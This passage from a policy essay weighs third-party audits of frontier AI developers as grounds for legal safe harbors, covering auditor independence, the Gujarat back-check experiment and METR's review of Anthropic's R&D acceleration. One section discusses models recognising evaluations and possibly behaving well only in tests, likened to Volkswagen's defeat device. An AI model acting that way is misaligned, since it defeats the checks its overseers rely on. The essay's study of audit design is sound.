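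Congress has considered tougher checks, including IVO inspections every six months under the Great American AI Act draft. Transformer reports that Rep. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations, but contains no binding federal safety standards. Evaluators could still find dangers, but without a fixed standard it would be hard to say which developers had earned a reward. The SAFE AI Act draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies, which would avoid relying on auditors who depend on fees, provided the government could recruit enough experts.

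### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Traditionally, each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution and reported to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

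Their two-year experiment covered 473 factories. They chose 233 at random for the new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system made several changes at once:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
3. Independent technicians went back to a random sample of factories soon after the audits and repeated the measurements.
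4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the technicians' readings.

The repeated measurements, known as back-checks, showed that audits under the old system were badly inaccurate. Auditors hired by the factories reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke, but the technicians found that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors had made them up.

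Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time were more honest where the researchers had assigned and paid them. The old system's failures therefore came largely from its incentives rather than from a lack of skill or equipment.

Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, a modest improvement on average. Honest reports led to these cuts because the regulator acted on them. The worst polluters made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them.

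The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Random assignment might have achieved little without the back-checks, or the back-checks little without random assignment. But the chemical industry's audits, which the companies paid for, had no detectable effect on accidents or emissions. The two cases are a good reason not to rely on auditors that companies choose for themselves.

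### How independent are AI auditors?

SB 813 allows an IVO to charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", as long as the fee does not depend on the result. That rule would not have solved Gujarat's problem, because an auditor who is paid the same whether its report is harsh or lenient can still lose next year's contract over a harsh one. Brundage and colleagues make the same point, and at level 3 they would require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor.

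Under AB 1405's more detailed rules, auditors may not evaluate their own work or assign someone who held a relevant job at the company in the past 12 months. The people doing an audit may not seek or accept a job with the company during it. An earlier version of the bill also banned them from taking a job there for a year afterward, but the enacted law does not. An auditor could therefore give a developer a favorable report and take a job there as soon as the audit ends.

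The evaluators' own rules have gaps too. The AEF-1 standard, published by a group of AI testing organizations called the AI Evaluator Forum, bars payment based on results and requires members to disclose conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the standard overlooks pending job offers and lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard also cannot remove an evaluator's worry that it will lose access to the next model if it writes a harsh report.

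Auditors have reputations to protect, as defenders of the usual arrangement point out, but that does not always prevent a bad audit. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supported the California bills, defends the arrangement by noting that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the books of Enron, an energy company that had hidden huge debts. But Andersen approved them even though it knew what its reputation was worth, and its collapse did not give Enron's investors their money back.

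Limiting the share of an auditor's fees that comes from one client would help in a larger industry. Accounting rules often treat a share of 10 or 15 percent as a warning sign. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers would need at least ten clients to stay within a 10 percent limit, which might mean auditing almost the whole industry.

Copying Gujarat looks more promising. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. In Illinois, SB 315 already lets the state divide its administrative costs among large developers. An amendment could let the state collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors. Back-checks would also be affordable. If a level 2 audit costs $1 million, having a second team repeat one audit in five would add an average of about $200,000 per audit.

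Developers could reasonably object to random assignment, because their auditor might have spent the previous year auditing a competitor. Strict confidentiality rules would help, and auditors could examine the most sensitive material on the developer's premises. But with only a few auditors, each would soon know every developer's secrets.

### What METR learned inside Anthropic

A recent case involves METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, including the risk that AI would speed up AI research so much that safety work could not keep pace. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ..."

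METR also read the private version, which was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said an overall speed-up above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was literally consistent with that figure, but readers could easily have taken it to mean 1.3.

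METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had understated how much AI was accelerating progress. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

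A short test of the model would not have uncovered this. For its September check of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model, along with benchmark scores, a questionnaire and one staff interview. For the later investigation, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The later investigation was closer to level 2 than level 1 in length and access, although METR was investigating one question, not auditing the whole company.

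METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Outsiders cannot properly check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic explained that the details could help other developers move faster, which is a plausible concern and arguably a safety one. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from it.

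Anthropic did not pay METR for this work, so changing who pays would not have made much difference. Anthropic still controlled who got access and what they could publish. METR criticized the company anyway, which shows that an evaluator that depends on access can be candid, but not that most would be. Anthropic could veto publication of an October review of another part of the same risk report, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic made no redactions, but the public may never hear about reviews that a company vetoes.

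A law could protect trade secrets from competitors while still letting the government see them. The forum post *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, about New York's frontier AI law, argues that confidentiality agreements should never prevent regulators from seeing an assessor's findings. That should be a minimum condition for any safe harbor. If a company's protection from lawsuits depends on an audit, at least one public official should be able to read the whole audit.

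### Can a test predict what a model will do at work?

Even an honest auditor with full access needs tests that measure the right thing. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that do this reliably.

Suppose a standard allowed the vaccine developer's agent to disable an alarm in fewer than one in 100,000 simulated shifts. To be 95 percent confident that the agent had met the standard, the auditor would need about 300,000 shifts without a failure. Computers can run that many, but the result would apply only to shifts like the simulated ones. If the simulated alarm rang once and stopped, the test would reveal little about how the agent would respond to an alarm that restarts the compressors all night while the agent is trying to cut the electricity bill.

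The agent might also realize that the warehouse is fake. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Models have become far more capable since then, so the best ones today can probably do better.

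A model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it, although recognition alone doesn't prove that it will. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that its diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a model could learn to behave well only in tests without anyone at the company intending it.

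Auditors can make this harder by building tests from records of real use, keeping the tests secret, and examining the model's inner workings for signs that it is treating a task as a test. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to store auditors' tests or train models on them. Auditors could also plant distinctive text in a test. If a later model reproduced that text, the developer would probably have broken the promise. None of these methods can guarantee that a model behaves the same way at work as it does in a test, so a court should treat a good test result as evidence that the model was safe, not as proof.

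### When should protection end?

An AI product can change the day after it passes an audit. The developer may give the agent a new tool, loosen a filter or rewrite its instructions without changing the underlying model. If the audited agent could only read the warehouse's temperature sensors, and an update then let it control the alarms, the audit would provide little information about the most dangerous thing the agent could now do.

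New models also arrive quickly. METR published its check of Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and had recorded its observations on the next version by September 23 (METR, 2026). An annual audit like the one in Illinois could easily miss several models.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that each certificate should list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and that a significant change should downgrade the certificate until an auditor reviews the change. They admit that nobody has agreed on which changes are significant. Developers might delay fixing safety problems if every small update suspended their protection. But if only a new model suspended it, the vaccine developer could add alarm controls and keep its immunity.

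A workable rule might require a developer seeking protection to show that the product that caused the harm matched the audited one in every way relevant to that harm. The developer could then fix a typing error without losing protection, but if it gave the agent control of alarms, claims about alarms would fall outside the safe harbor until an auditor had tested the new feature.

Lawmakers also have to decide what happens to developers whose auditor loses its license. Ball proposed ending their protection, but that would punish some that behaved well. Letting them keep it for months would protect others that chose the auditor because it was lax. A fair compromise seems to be a short deadline for a new audit, with no protection for any developer that misled the old auditor.

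### Should governments wait for better auditors?

Few people understand frontier models well enough to audit them, and many of these people have worked for the developers or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but would let recent employees help with narrow technical tasks because there might otherwise be too few experts.

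Auditing frontier developers may take relatively few people. METR's investigation at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or roughly 28 weeks of one person's work. If a full audit took four times as much work, auditing ten developers once a year would require, by a rough guess, around two dozen people. If that guess is close, a state could start with the largest developers before an auditing profession develops. Auditing every company that uses AI for hiring or lending would take vastly more people.

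The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as "premature". It argued that a registry without clear standards would encourage audits of uneven quality and breed distrust, Citizen Portal reports. The Transparency Coalition called the bill "a good first step." The Chamber was right that registration is weak evidence of quality, but waiting also has drawbacks. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that other auditing professions took decades to develop, usually in response to failures and crises. As a would-be certifier, Fathom stands to gain from an early start, but the history supports one, since auditors learn which methods work partly by using them.

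A bad audit does more harm if a government grants immunity because of it. If Illinois's first audits turn out to be shallow, the public will learn less than it hoped, but injured people will still be able to sue. If a state had granted immunity based on the same audits, those people would have lost their claims because of an auditor's mistake. Governments can therefore require audits now, while the methods are still poor, and wait to offer protection from lawsuits until back-checks show that the auditors are usually right.
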